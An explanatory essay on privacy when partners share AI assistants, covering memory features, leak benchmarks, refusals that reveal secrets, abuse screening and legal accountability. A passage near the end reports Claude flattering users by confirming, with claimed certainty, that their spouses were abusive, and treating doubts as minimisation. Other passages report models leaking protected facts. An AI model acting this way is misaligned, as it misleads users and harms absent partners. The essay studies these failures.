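| Two private chats feeding one mediator | Helen | Both partners' messages, unless the developer filters them | Whatever the developer told them at the start |
| A joint chat | Helen and Farid | Everything in the joint chat | Nothing is private, and the AI has heard nothing elsewhere |

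Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether chats on a shared login are private. Helen may think a chat she opened alone is hers, while Farid thinks both of them can read anything in the account. A family plan avoids this only if it gives each partner their own login. A voice assistant in the kitchen has to identify who is speaking before it can apply any rule about who may hear the answer, and even if it identifies Helen, Farid may be standing next to her.

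A shared login can also lead an AI to treat two people as one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers normally train chat models on conversations with a single user. When several people write, the software they tested puts all the messages into a single user turn and marks who wrote each one. A shared login doesn't supply those names, so the memory could contain "my husband never listens" and "my wife hides money" with no sign that different people wrote them, and Farid might get advice that draws on both.

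If Farid and Helen have separate logins, he can't read her chats and his assistant can't recall them. But Helen can't control what he tells his assistant about her. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that they store personal details, including those about family, relationships and health. Farid's account may therefore hold a lot of information about Helen that she can't read, correct or delete.

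A mediator that draws on two private chats is in the same position as a therapist who takes calls between sessions. As Yang and colleagues note, it may have more information than any one of the people it serves, and it has to decide what to use and what to tell whom. The joint chat is much simpler, as long as the AI uses nothing from either partner's private chats. If it does use something from them, it is acting as that kind of mediator without Helen and Farid knowing.

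### What ChatGPT remembers and who can see it

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* described a memory that can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A list of sources may appear below a reply. So if Farid uses the shared login to ask how much the couple can spend on a holiday, ChatGPT might take the second loan into account and list Helen's chat as a source.

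To prevent this, Helen would have to delete the chat, any memory ChatGPT may have saved from it, and any file or email that also mentions the loan. A saved memory remains after its chat is deleted, and telling ChatGPT not to mention the loan again doesn't delete the original record.

She could have used a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. She could also lock the chat, which stops new messages in it from personalising other chats, though ChatGPT keeps any memories it saved before she locked it. But according to the index in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help section in mid-November 2026, the lock uses an account PIN, and it is Farid's account too. These features work badly for two people who both own the account, though they suit a single owner who wants to hide a chat from others who might see the screen.

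People can share a paid plan without sharing an AI's memory. OpenAI explains on its help page for business customers that each memory belongs to an individual account and doesn't transfer to other users, even in the same workspace.

For a while ChatGPT also offered a real joint chat. When group chats became available worldwide in November 2025, up to 20 people could join one, and personal memory stayed out of it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*. OpenAI had taught the model to decide when to reply and when to stay quiet, the timing problem the mediation researchers studied. Since 9 July 2026, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* said in early December that people could still read their existing chats and, outside the UK, keep writing in them for the time being.

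The closest remaining option in ChatGPT seems to be a shared project, a folder of chats, files and instructions that several people can use. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, as of early December 2026, everyone in the project can see its chats. The AI can't draw on any member's personal memories or outside chats, and nobody can change that setting. It also can't refer to the project in chats outside it, so Farid's private assistant wouldn't have access to what the couple had discussed there.

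This is close to what a couple would expect from a joint chat, but it carries two risks. If Helen starts a new chat inside the project to think something over, Farid can open it, and an icon shows him who started it. Also, the partner who set up the project owns it and can delete it or remove the other partner, so that person controls the record if the couple separate badly. A member who leaves loses their own chats unless they save a copy first.

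Connected accounts can undo the separation between two private chats. If Farid connects an email account that he and Helen share, his assistant can read emails from her sister, which Helen never typed into any chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT may, when permitted, create new memories after using a connected app. Disconnecting the app stops future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used its contents.

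The same applies to personal agents, which act for their users as well as answer them. Fortune reported in December 2026, in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse", that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's help index lists a page on what a Dot can access and when it needs approval. But that approval would come from Farid, even though half the letters are Helen's. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what happens to "your family's data" when an earlier OpenAI agent reads somebody's calendar and email, and the same question applies to any of these products.

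### Whether a flow fits its setting

Most tests of AI privacy rest on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which somebody shared the information, so facts aren't sorted into private and public ones. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), the norms specify the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the subject, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information moves.

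Helen sends the AI financial information about herself, her brother and arguably Farid, to get help with telling Farid herself. If the AI then includes the loan in Farid's holiday budget, it changes both who receives the information and the terms on which it is shared. The theory can therefore explain why the AI would be wrong to tell Farid about the loan, even though Helen ought to tell him.

It is less helpful when the norms are unsettled. Some couples read each other's messages and others would be appalled by the idea, and nobody has had time to develop customs for chatbots. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared by several users, deals with this by taking its privacy labels from individuals' survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. That helps with strangers, but Helen and Farid may have different norms for the same fact,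 and labelling each of them separately doesn't determine whose norm applies.

A deeper difficulty is that contextual integrity starts from the setting in which Helen shared the information, whereas Karpel's test for family secrets depends on how much the information matters to the person who doesn't know it. The second loan is therefore confidential under contextual integrity, even though Karpel's test makes it very much Farid's business. Contextual integrity could also take in the norms of marriage, which seem to include one against hiding the joint savings, but it doesn't clearly rank them against the norms of the private chat. A developer who considers only the chat will build an assistant that helps Helen keep the loan secret for as long as she likes.

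Users may care more about rules for handling their information than about the recipient's discretion. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study by Tran and colleagues in which 300 ChatGPT users judged imagined flows of information. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Anonymisation wouldn't help between spouses, though, because each would recognise details such as a brother who keeps borrowing money.

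### Tests of whether models keep information apart

An early benchmark, ConfAIde (2023), found a gap between models' knowledge of privacy and their behavior. Later tests added long-term memory. CIMemories gives a model stored facts about an invented person and a task, such as writing to a landlord. The benchmark labels which facts would be inappropriate to share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models shared inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%. On another benchmark, PersistBench, the median failure rate for bringing memories from one part of life into another was 53%.

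Training may contribute to this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) suggests that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness can start to use information from its memory too readily, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and An, 2025) tested assistants that search through a user's emails and chats, and found that they leaked secrets in up to 26.56% of interactions. A privacy instruction reduced this to 5.12%, but the search step still retrieved the secrets, so privacy depended on the model not revealing them.

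Models leak more private information when a whole group will see the reply. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 562 invented workplace group chats. The model spoke for one employee and had notes on that person, which included both sensitive facts, such as a health condition, and ordinary preferences. A colleague then asked an innocent question about scheduling or travel. In one comparison, the researchers told the model who shouldn't learn the sensitive fact. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of cases when only one colleague would see the reply and in 26.7% when the whole group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 9.9% and 23.5%.

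Without any such warning, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49.0% of the group chats. The strictest privacy instruction reduced that to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. With an instruction to check each piece of information step by step, the leak rate was 12.9% and the share of useful answers was 71.9%. Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models who was in the conversation and who ought to know what, and the stronger models often answered correctly but still leaked.

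A couple's joint chat has only one other reader, so the one-to-one rates are probably a better guide to it. But Helen and Farid are a harder case because Farid has a claim to know about the savings, whereas a colleague plainly has no claim to somebody's medical history. The test counted any disclosure of the sensitive fact as a leak, which would be too simple a rule for a marriage.

*GateMem* (2026) is closer to a couple's situation because one of its four settings is a household. In each of 23 invented episodes, about ten people share one assistant with one memory. Given the entire history, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 73.4% of legitimate household requests. It broke the access rules in 16.8% of 184 checks and mishandled deleted information in 11.4%. The benchmark multiplies the three success rates (0.734 × 0.832 × 0.886) for an overall score of about 54%. When the assistant retrieved only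 selected earlier messages, it answered 51.1% of the requests correctly and broke the access rules in 19.0% of checks. Adding details of who was asking and what they were allowed to see reduced access failures to 14.7%, but correct answers also fell to 39.1%.

Not all of the 16.8% were leaks, because a reply also failed if the assistant didn't refuse or redact when it should have. Some refusals also revealed private information. In one of the medical cases, a relative tried to find out which of two charts belonged to a patient. The assistant gave an answer it classed as redacted, but the answer confirmed a connection with a chart for sexually transmitted infections. Saying "I can't tell you about Helen's loan" would be the same mistake, because it reveals that Helen has a loan.

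Farid can also keep asking, every evening if he wants. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in several multi-user tasks. In one, the models had to guard confidential records from people who weren't entitled to them, including some who falsely claimed permission. Privacy violations increased as the conversations went on.

None of these benchmarks is about partners. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists another, PiSAs, but its 85 scenarios, with four to ten users each, are set in organisations. Some of the models tested are also out of date. Newer models are very good at not stating a secret outright, so the remaining danger is that they reveal it indirectly.

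### How a refusal gives the secret away

Jordan asks the couple's AI mediator whether Alex has been hiding anything. Suppose that in one in ten couples like them, one partner is hiding an affair, and the mediator always knows. The mediator says "I can't discuss that" whenever there is an affair, and also 5% of the time when there isn't, perhaps because the question sounded sensitive.

Out of 1,000 such couples, 100 have a hidden affair, and in all 100 the partner who asks is told "I can't discuss that." Partners in 45 of the other 900 couples get the same answer. Since 100 of the 145 refusals involve an affair, Jordan's estimate of the chance that Alex is having one should rise from 10% to about 69%. The refusal reveals most of what Jordan wanted to know, even though the mediator hasn't told him anything about Alex.

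A reassuring answer also lets anyone who gets it rule out an affair, because the mediator never gives one when there is an affair.

The developer could make the mediator refuse more often when there is nothing to hide:

| Refusals when there is no affair | Unnecessary refusals, out of 900 couples | Chance of an affair after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 69% |
| 20% | 180 | 36% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
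| 100% | 900 | 10% |

Only the last row protects Alex completely. If the mediator gives the same reply in every case, Jordan learns nothing from it, and the chance stays at 10%. But the mediator then can't reassure the 900 people with faithful partners either. They may be upset by this unless it has told every couple at the start that it never answers such questions.

The replies also have to match in tone, length and timing. A mediator that gives the standard refusal and then adds that honesty is important in a marriage has probably revealed that it is keeping a secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that even ordinary answers can carry statistical traces of secrets that a model correctly refuses to state.

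### Advice that knows too much

Suppose Jordan never asks about an affair. He asks whether he and Alex should buy a flat together, and the mediator, which has read Alex's confession, suggests waiting a year. This is good advice, but it leaks information about the affair, just as the refusal did.

Suppose 10% of couples have a hidden affair, and the mediator recommends waiting to 80% of them and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 couples, 80 with an affair and 180 without one get this advice, so the chance that a couple who gets it has a hidden affair is 80 ÷ 260, or about 31%. If the mediator also advises Jordan to keep a separate bank account, and that advice is equally strong evidence and independent of the first, the chance rises to 64%. Most people won't calculate this, but a suspicious husband may well wonder why the AI keeps telling him to be careful.

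*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak. Five recent models were given the memories of invented people, some of which pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, flights and meals. A separate model read only the incoming message and the reply, and guessed the person's secret. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers took the rate at which it guessed correctly and subtracted the rate at which it named the same fact when the memory didn't contain it.

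The table shows the results when the models had instructions to protect privacy:

| Model | Stated the secret | Gave it away by inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The models revealed private facts by making considerate requests that the task didn't require, such as a fridge for medication, or alcohol-free drinks and fully cooked food. If Helen were pregnant and hadn't told Farid, an assistant that made requests like these when booking their anniversary dinner would have revealed the pregnancy to him.

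These rates are higher than the risk from one email because the researchers took five replies in each case and counted a leak if a guesser could work out the fact from any of them within three tries. But the guesser was a stranger with only one message to go on. Farid knows what Helen usually drinks, so he may find it easier to guess.

The privacy instruction was still worth having. Without it, GPT-6.1-Sol's inference rate was 40.8%, and adding it lowered the model's score for meeting people's actual requirements only from 95.1% to 94.8%. Huang and colleagues also suggest asking for things discreetly, for instance by checking whether a room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. This is harder for a couples mediator, because the recipient is the person most likely to ask why.

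### Turning the secrets policies into software

A developer could give the partners separate memories, imitating a therapist who keeps every confidence. *AIM* (2026) presents a memory system of this kind for groups of users. It separates private items, which it retrieves only in their owner's conversations, from a pool that everyone can use. The system enforces this limit during retrieval, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to withhold private items.

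This improves on what a human can do. If Jordan asks his assistant what Alex has said, it can answer, "I can't see anything Alex writes." That is true for every couple, so Jordan's estimate stays at 10%, and nobody has lied to him. The main weakness of AIM's version is that software sorts the information, so one wrong label would put the affair in the shared pool. For a couple, it would be safer to treat everything from a private chat as private unless its author says otherwise. The drawback is that neither assistant can notice that the two accounts conflict, so Jordan's may spend months helping him to be more patient with a husband who is seeing somebody else.

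The software version of a no-secrets policy is one open record that both partners can read, much like a shared project. The AI can use everything it knows and has no secrets to keep from either partner. But people will tell it less, as Caldwell's clients told him less, and a frightened partner may tell it nothing. Helen can also rehearse her confession with another chatbot, so the shared record may leave out the important part. Partners forget much of what they say in a joint session, but because the record lasts, Farid could reread Helen's angriest paragraph a year later.

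The third design shares information only after the speaker has approved the wording. Helen talks to the AI privately about the loan, and it drafts a message, such as "I lent my brother more money in August and should have told you. Can we talk about it on Sunday?" She edits it as she likes, and only the text she approves goes to Farid and into the joint chat. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a test for a related kind of memory, in which an assistant must decide when to avoid private information, when to ask for it, and when to restore it with the user's consent. This design comes close to the voluntary disclosure that Butler and colleagues recommend, and it lets Helen see the exact words beforehand, which a therapist speaking in a live session can't offer.

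But Helen might approve a message like "I've been a bit careless with money lately", which is true but tells Farid almost nothing. He may assume that the AI has checked it, so the joint chat should label it as Helen's own statement and say that the AI doesn't vouch for it.

Helen might also approve nothing, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the mediator may still read her private chat. Suppose Farid believes the couple have $12,000 in savings. They want to keep $8,000 for emergencies, and ask the mediator what they can spend on a holiday. By Farid's figures, they can spend $4,000. But Helen's second loan was $5,000, so only $7,000 is left and they can't afford a holiday.

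If the mediator has read Helen's chat, it has no good reply. If it answers $4,000, it misleads Farid by leaving out what it has read, and he might book flights based on that figure. If it tells them to stay at home, he will ask why. A mediator that has seen only the approved text will also answer $4,000. That answer will be just as wrong, but the deception will be Helen's rather than the mediator's, and she is the one who can correct it.

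For this reason, it seems better to keep unapproved text away from the mediator than to let it read everything and hope it is discreet. This also rules out closely copying Caldwell's discretion by having the AI read both private chats and decide case by case what to pass on. Caldwell can take weeks over such a decision and be held accountable for it, while the models in these tests often disclosed facts they had been told to protect.

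A developer can reduce the harm from the mediator's ignorance by having it ask every couple for the same basic information. If it always asks for a current bank statement before advising on spending, Farid can't infer anything from the request, and the loan shows up on the statement. An affair doesn't appear on any document the mediator could routinely ask for, so in Alex's case the mediator would still rely on him to speak.

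## Abuse, coercion and danger

Most of the therapists' rules assume that both partners can speak freely. Suppose Helen can't. Farid goes through her phone most evenings, she needs his permission to spend more than $50, and last winter, during an argument about her brother, he pushed her into a door. She didn't tell him about the loan because she was afraid of him. In their first joint session, the therapist gently asks her why it was so hard to tell him.

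If Helen answers honestly, Farid may punish her for it at home. McCollum and Stith (2008), in *Couples Treatment for IPV* (intimate partner violence), report this as the main practical objection to joint sessions. The therapist encourages a woman to air her grievances, and her partner's willingness to attend may make her feel safer than she is. If Helen protects herself by saying she is bad with money, the therapist may start working on her budgeting. *When Intimate Partner Violence Meets Same Sex Couples*, a research review, reports that fear kept victims from describing the abuse accurately and that therapists' remarks occasionally led to more violence.

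Even-handed language is also a danger, because describing the couple's pattern can imply that Helen is partly responsible for what Farid does to her. The family therapist Michele Bograd complained that systemic accounts "either implicate the battered woman or diffuse responsibility for male violence". McCollum and Stith think this criticism is out of date, because few systemic therapists would now say a woman's behaviour causes her partner's violence. In their view, a therapist can hold Farid responsible for the push and still look at how the couple argue.

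### Asking each partner alone

Violence is common among couples in therapy, but they seldom give it as their reason for coming. According to Psychiatric Times, it typically affects more than half of couples in marriage therapy, and a short questionnaire or structured interview readily detects it. The American Counseling Association recommends seeing the partners separately and using both questionnaires and open questions. A questionnaire can list particular acts, such as pushing or choking, so Helen can answer it without thinking of herself as abused. An open question like "What happens when you say no to him?" may bring out the $50 rule, which the questionnaire might not cover.

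The therapist also needs to know what kind of violence it is. The sociologist Michael Johnson distinguished situational violence, in which a conflict gets out of hand and one or both partners become aggressive, from intimate terrorism, in which one partner uses violence as part of a general effort to dominate the other. That effort is a form of coercive control, which works through threats, surveillance, isolation or control of money. Coercive control can exist with very little physical violence, so counting violent incidents isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart. McCollum and Stith name fear and pervasive control as the distinguishing signs. Situational violence is usually less frequent and less likely to escalate, but it can still be fatal.

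Schacht, Dimidjian and colleagues (2009), in *Domestic Violence Assessment Procedures Among Couple Therapists*, surveyed 620 couples therapists. According to a summary by Mental Health Update (2009), fewer than 4% consistently followed important published guidelines for domestic violence screening, and only a minority considered the victim's safety when choosing a treatment.

### Joint treatment after violence

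*Battering and couples therapy* (Mederos and Bograd, 1999) presents the arguments for and against joint treatment and offers clinicians a "beginning framework". It recommends that therapists screen every couple for battering and use the result to choose the form of treatment. The advocacy site StopVAW sets demanding conditions for couples counselling. The therapist must be convinced that the violence, threats and psychological abuse have stopped, and must have discussed the risks with the woman privately. The woman must feel safe and have made a safety plan with a victims' advocate.

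McCollum and Stith disagree with the first of these conditions because they think joint treatment could stop the violence. They argue that many violent couples stay together, that conflict in a marriage strongly predicts assault, and that treating the partners separately may leave that conflict unchanged. American states have mostly been more cautious. McCollum and Stith cite a 2005 analysis in which 68% of the states with standards for treating violent partners prohibited couples treatment during the main domestic violence programme.

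With their colleague Karen Rosen, they developed a programme for couples with mild to moderate violence who both want to stay together. It excludes couples if either partner has caused injuries that needed medical care or won't give up ready access to handguns. The partners spend most of the first six weeks in separate treatment. After that, every joint session begins and ends with separate meetings, so a frightened partner can speak before the session starts and again before going home.

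In a trial published in 2004, Stith and colleagues randomly assigned 42 couples to take the programme either on their own (20 couples) or in a group with other couples (22). Nine couples who never began treatment served as a comparison. Couples treated in groups improved on aggression, marital satisfaction and attitudes to wife-beating, while those treated on their own showed no significant change on these measures. Women treated in either format reported less repeated violence than women in the untreated couples. Two years on, one of the 19 women the researchers reached said her partner had been violent since the six-month follow-up.

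This is encouraging, but the random assignment only compared two kinds of joint treatment. The untreated couples had dropped out before starting, so they may have been less motivated or more violent to begin with. The women the researchers couldn't reach may also have been worse off than the 19 they reached.

Daniel O'Leary's team made a more relevant comparison, between joint groups and separate groups for men and women. Dropout and repeated violence didn't differ significantly between the two formats. A wife qualified only if she said in a separate interview that she was comfortable with joint treatment and not afraid to speak in front of her husband, so Helen wouldn't have been in the study.

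The largest trial, by Frank Dunford, assigned 861 US Navy couples to a men's group, a couples' group, close monitoring or no formal treatment. Wives' reports of violence didn't differ significantly among the four conditions after six months or a year. But only two wives attended the couples' group for every five men, and further violence could damage any of the men's careers. The trial therefore provides little evidence about ordinary couples who attend together.

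The evidence is limited. *Couples Therapy for Intimate Partner Violence*, a meta-analysis, combined only six studies from a search that returned 1,733 citations. It seems that specialised joint treatment can be reasonably safe for carefully screened couples with situational violence, but none of this supports ordinary couples therapy for Helen. Refusing every couple with any history of violence also has drawbacks. According to the review of same-sex couples, some clients responded by giving up on treatment.

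### An exception to the no-secrets policy

A separate interview is useless if Farid will hear the answers. Under a strict no-secrets policy, telling the therapist about the door privately is hardly safer than mentioning it in front of Farid. This may be why Caldwell's clients so seldom told Caldwell about violence.

The usual solution is an exception for physical safety, like the one in the Houston clinic's consent form. That would cover the push, but possibly not the phone checks or the $50 rule. A broader exception could cover anything one partner fears the other would punish them for revealing. Alex might then claim it for his affair because he dreads Jordan's reaction, and the therapist would have to judge whether he fears harm or only a terrible conversation.

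The therapist's next step can also reveal that Helen disclosed something. If the therapist interviews them separately and then cancels the joint sessions, Farid will want to know what Helen said. It helps if the therapist interviews every couple separately, asks both partners the same questions, and explains at the start that she sometimes recommends individual work first. She also has to be careful about what she writes down and where. NNEDV's *Mental Health Treatment for IPV Survivors* (2019) calls confidentiality and appropriate records critical to survivors' safety, and Farid could learn what Helen said in private from a note in a file he can read.

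### Duties to warn and report

Some disclosures override any policy on secrets. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill her. The psychologist alerted the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976 California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning that person or telling the police. Many American states now have some version of this duty. Others only permit a warning, and in 1999 the Texas supreme court declined to impose a duty.

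If Farid privately tells a Californian therapist that he will kill Helen if she leaves, the therapist probably has to act. If Helen says that he pushed her, the therapist usually doesn't have to report it, because most states let a competent adult decide whether to involve the authorities. Therapists do have to report suspected child abuse, and often abuse of elderly or dependent adults. They should explain these limits on confidentiality before the interview, since a report may bring an investigator to the house while Helen still lives there.

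These rules were written for professionals, not chatbots. A developer who wanted to apply similar rules to a chatbot would need to know how often the model correctly judges whether there is abuse, and who is typing.

### How well models recognise abuse

Even fairly old models can recognise a clear case of abuse. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 50 short descriptions based on people's real experiences of partner violence, and both models identified all 50. But the researchers had written up each case tidily, with one main problem, which made the test easier. They also included no ordinary quarrels that a model might mistake for abuse, so the test gives no useful rate of false alarms. Recognising risk is harder in live conversation. The same paper cites an earlier study in which Amanda, a therapy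 chatbot, correctly identified risks of various kinds in only a minority of the cases that a human coder picked out.

A victim may not describe what is happening as abuse. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request in the voice of a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location and has told her that she would have nothing to hide if she loved him. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises for resisting and takes all the blame. The researchers gave versions of this request to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

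GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter every time. The other five models declined in 70% of the English replies but only 20% of the Chinese ones. DeepSeek, one of the five, declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. Partners who write to the same AI in different languages could therefore get quite different protection. In English, the five models identified the boyfriend's behaviour as control in 54% to 64% of replies, depending on what excuse the woman gave for him.

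Every version of the request involved control, so this test can't measure false alarms either. It also treats refusing outright as the best response, which is debatable. A woman may know that an apology will keep her safe tonight. A model that asks what her partner might do if she doesn't send one would help her more than a model that only refuses. Models can also help the abuser. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), by the same researchers, found that some models were more willing to write an abuser's justifications when the target was a partner rather than a stranger.

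A model that recognises harm may still give poor advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum with the most popular human replies. In one post, a woman's husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery shop. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling, where she might be least able to speak.

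On 891 posts that all four models had classed as harmful, 64% of the stay-or-leave language in human replies favoured leaving, compared with 39% in the models' replies. Reddit commenters are quick to recommend a break-up and don't have to live with the result, so their advice isn't a standard of correctness. The models were also small and cheap. But the gap remained even on posts the models had classed as harmful, so better detection alone wouldn't close it.

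Models also differ in how often they report abuse. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from the same forum and changed only the genders. The table shows how often each model reported partner violence.

| Model | Woman describes a man | Man describes a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% |
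| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% |

All four models flagged fewer cases when the victim was a man and the other person a woman. Some of this gap may be defensible, because the same act can be more dangerous from a stronger partner, but it could also leave abused men without help. The difference between models is larger. When a woman described a man, Llama reported violence in at least 70 posts where GPT didn't. Nobody had established which posts involved abuse, so GPT may be missing many cases, Llama may be raising many false alarms, or both.

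### Screening a thousand couples

In an invented example, 1,000 couples use an app that screens for abuse, and there is abuse in 150 of the relationships. The app's test detects 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other couples. It therefore finds 120 couples, misses 30, and flags 85 in which there is no abuse. About 59% of the 205 flags are correct.

The same test does better or worse depending on who uses the app:

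| Couples with abuse, out of 1,000 | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 85 | 59% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

A clinic where half the couples have a history of violence could take a flag for abuse quite seriously. In a general chatbot, where perhaps one in twenty users who complain about a partner is being abused, most flags would be wrong. The absence of a flag doesn't prove safety either. With 150 abused partners, 30 of the 795 couples who get no flag still involve abuse.

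The developer could make the test more sensitive. If it caught 90% of the 150 but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, it would miss only 15 couples and wrongly flag 170. That would be a good trade if the app responded to a flag only by asking a careful question in private, but a terrible one if each flag led to a call to the police or the app telling someone that their partner is an abuser.

### When an abuser can open the account

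Helen may be under surveillance before she asks for help. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 ways abusive partners watch or harass people, including through shared cloud accounts, phone plans, trackers and smart home devices. A chatbot gives Farid another way, because if he has her password, he can read her question about leaving or ask the assistant what it remembers about her. A connected email account may show him a reply from a refuge, and a smart speaker in the kitchen may keep a record of what she asked it while he was out.

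An abusive man may not need to watch his partner secretly. He could insist on a shared login, arguing that honest couples have nothing to hide. He could then monitor her through the open record that software designers might offer as a no-secrets policy.

The obvious defences can make things worse. If Helen changes the password, Farid will find he is locked out, and if she deletes her history, he may ask what was in it. Prakash and colleagues asked experts to assess how GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, answered questions about this sort of abuse. More than four in five answers were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The experts noted 80 failures to warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate. Eleven answers recommended changing passwords on shared accounts, where this was unlikely to work.

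The specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones. These were older models without extended reasoning, so current models may well give better technical advice. They would still have to ask who else uses an account before recommending changes to it.

### What to do after a flag

In a joint chat, the AI shouldn't show that it suspects abuse. If it gave a hotline number, used the word "abuse" or asked "Are you afraid of him?", Farid would learn what Helen had accidentally revealed. The AI can stop asking Helen to list her complaints. It can also suggest a break, provided it does the same with couples it hasn't flagged.

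In a private chat the AI can ask more, but only if the chat really is private. Unlike a therapist, who can see Helen alone in a room, an AI can't tell whether Farid will read the conversation later or is typing as Helen to find out what she has said. Before asking about violence, it should therefore ask whether anyone else can open the account. Even this question leaves a record, so the safest place for basic information is a notice that every user sees, explaining who can read the chats, what remains after they are deleted and where to get help from another device.

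If she can talk safely, the AI could ask whether she is hurt, whether he has threatened to kill her and what usually happens when she refuses him. It should be slow to tell her what to do. An expert quoted in *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) warned that harmless-sounding advice to "set boundaries" can provoke more severe abuse. Telling her to leave tonight can also be dangerous, because violence often gets worse around a separation. A domestic violence advocate can help her plan the timing, and she can contact one from a friend's phone. If she is in immediate danger, the AI should direct her to the emergency services before asking questions.

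The rest of the product has to be equally discreet. A flag shouldn't appear in the chat's title, in a follow-up email or in a memory that the assistant might use when Farid asks about the weekend. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* describes an audit of domestic violence chatbots in 22 countries that examined their privacy policies and how covertly people could use them.

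### Labelling the wrong partner

The facts about the loan can also make Farid look like the victim. A model checking for financial abuse and gaslighting could find both in his account, and Farid might sincerely agree.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, found a group of conversations like this. Over 15 to more than 100 exchanges, Claude confirmed users' descriptions of their spouses as abusive or manipulative, using phrases such as "textbook abuse" and "100% certain". Claude typically treated users' doubts, or any context they supplied, as evidence that they were minimising the abuse. A model that reasons this way can't accept anything the user says as evidence against the label. Some of the spouses may well have been abusive, but Claude had heard only one side and couldn't have been certain. Users drew up exit plans and scripts for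 confrontations based on its answers.

A false label can break up a marriage that was merely unhappy. It can also help an abuser, who may tell Helen that even the AI thinks she is the problem. A therapist who hears accusations from both partners can interview each of them and find out who is afraid and who has had to give up friends, money or privacy. McCollum and Stith point out that when women living with a controlling partner use violence, they typically do so in self-defence, so asking who hit whom isn't enough.

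A chatbot with only Farid's account can't settle this, but it can still give him much of the help he needs. If he says he is afraid of Helen, the chatbot can take that seriously, ask what she has done and tell him where to find support. It can show him how to secure his own phone and email. It should refuse to help him read her messages or track her car, however frightened he sounds. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers.

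## Legal protection and accountability

Suppose Helen files for divorce, and Farid's lawyer wants to know everything she has said about the loans. She has discussed them with the couple's therapist and with ChatGPT. American law treats the two conversations very differently, even if she used the same words in both.

### What backs up a therapist's promise

A state board can suspend or revoke the licence of a therapist who breaks a promise of confidentiality. Helen can sue for malpractice if the therapist fell below the profession's standard of care and this harmed Helen. If the therapist belongs to CAMFT, the association can investigate her, and failing to cooperate with its ethics committee is itself a violation. An association's code can also affect therapists who aren't members. South Carolina's licensing board, for example, uses the AAMFT code to settle ambiguities in its own rules, which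 prevail if the two conflict.

A partner who doesn't attend the therapy still has some recourse. If Farid's individual therapist declares that Helen is a narcissist, Helen usually can't sue for malpractice, because she was never the therapist's patient, but she can generally complain to the licensing board. If ChatGPT says the same thing, she has no board to complain to. People harmed by chatbots can still go to court. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead after a teenager's suicide, though it would be much harder to prove that a chatbot ended a marriage.

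The codes also give each partner some control over the records. Under AAMFT's standard 2.3, a therapist who treats a couple needs written authorisation from each competent person before giving anyone access to the records. CAMFT's standard 2.2 requires every member of the unit in treatment to sign before the therapist discloses information from any of them. So if Farid asks for the therapist's notes, his partner must also authorise their release in writing.

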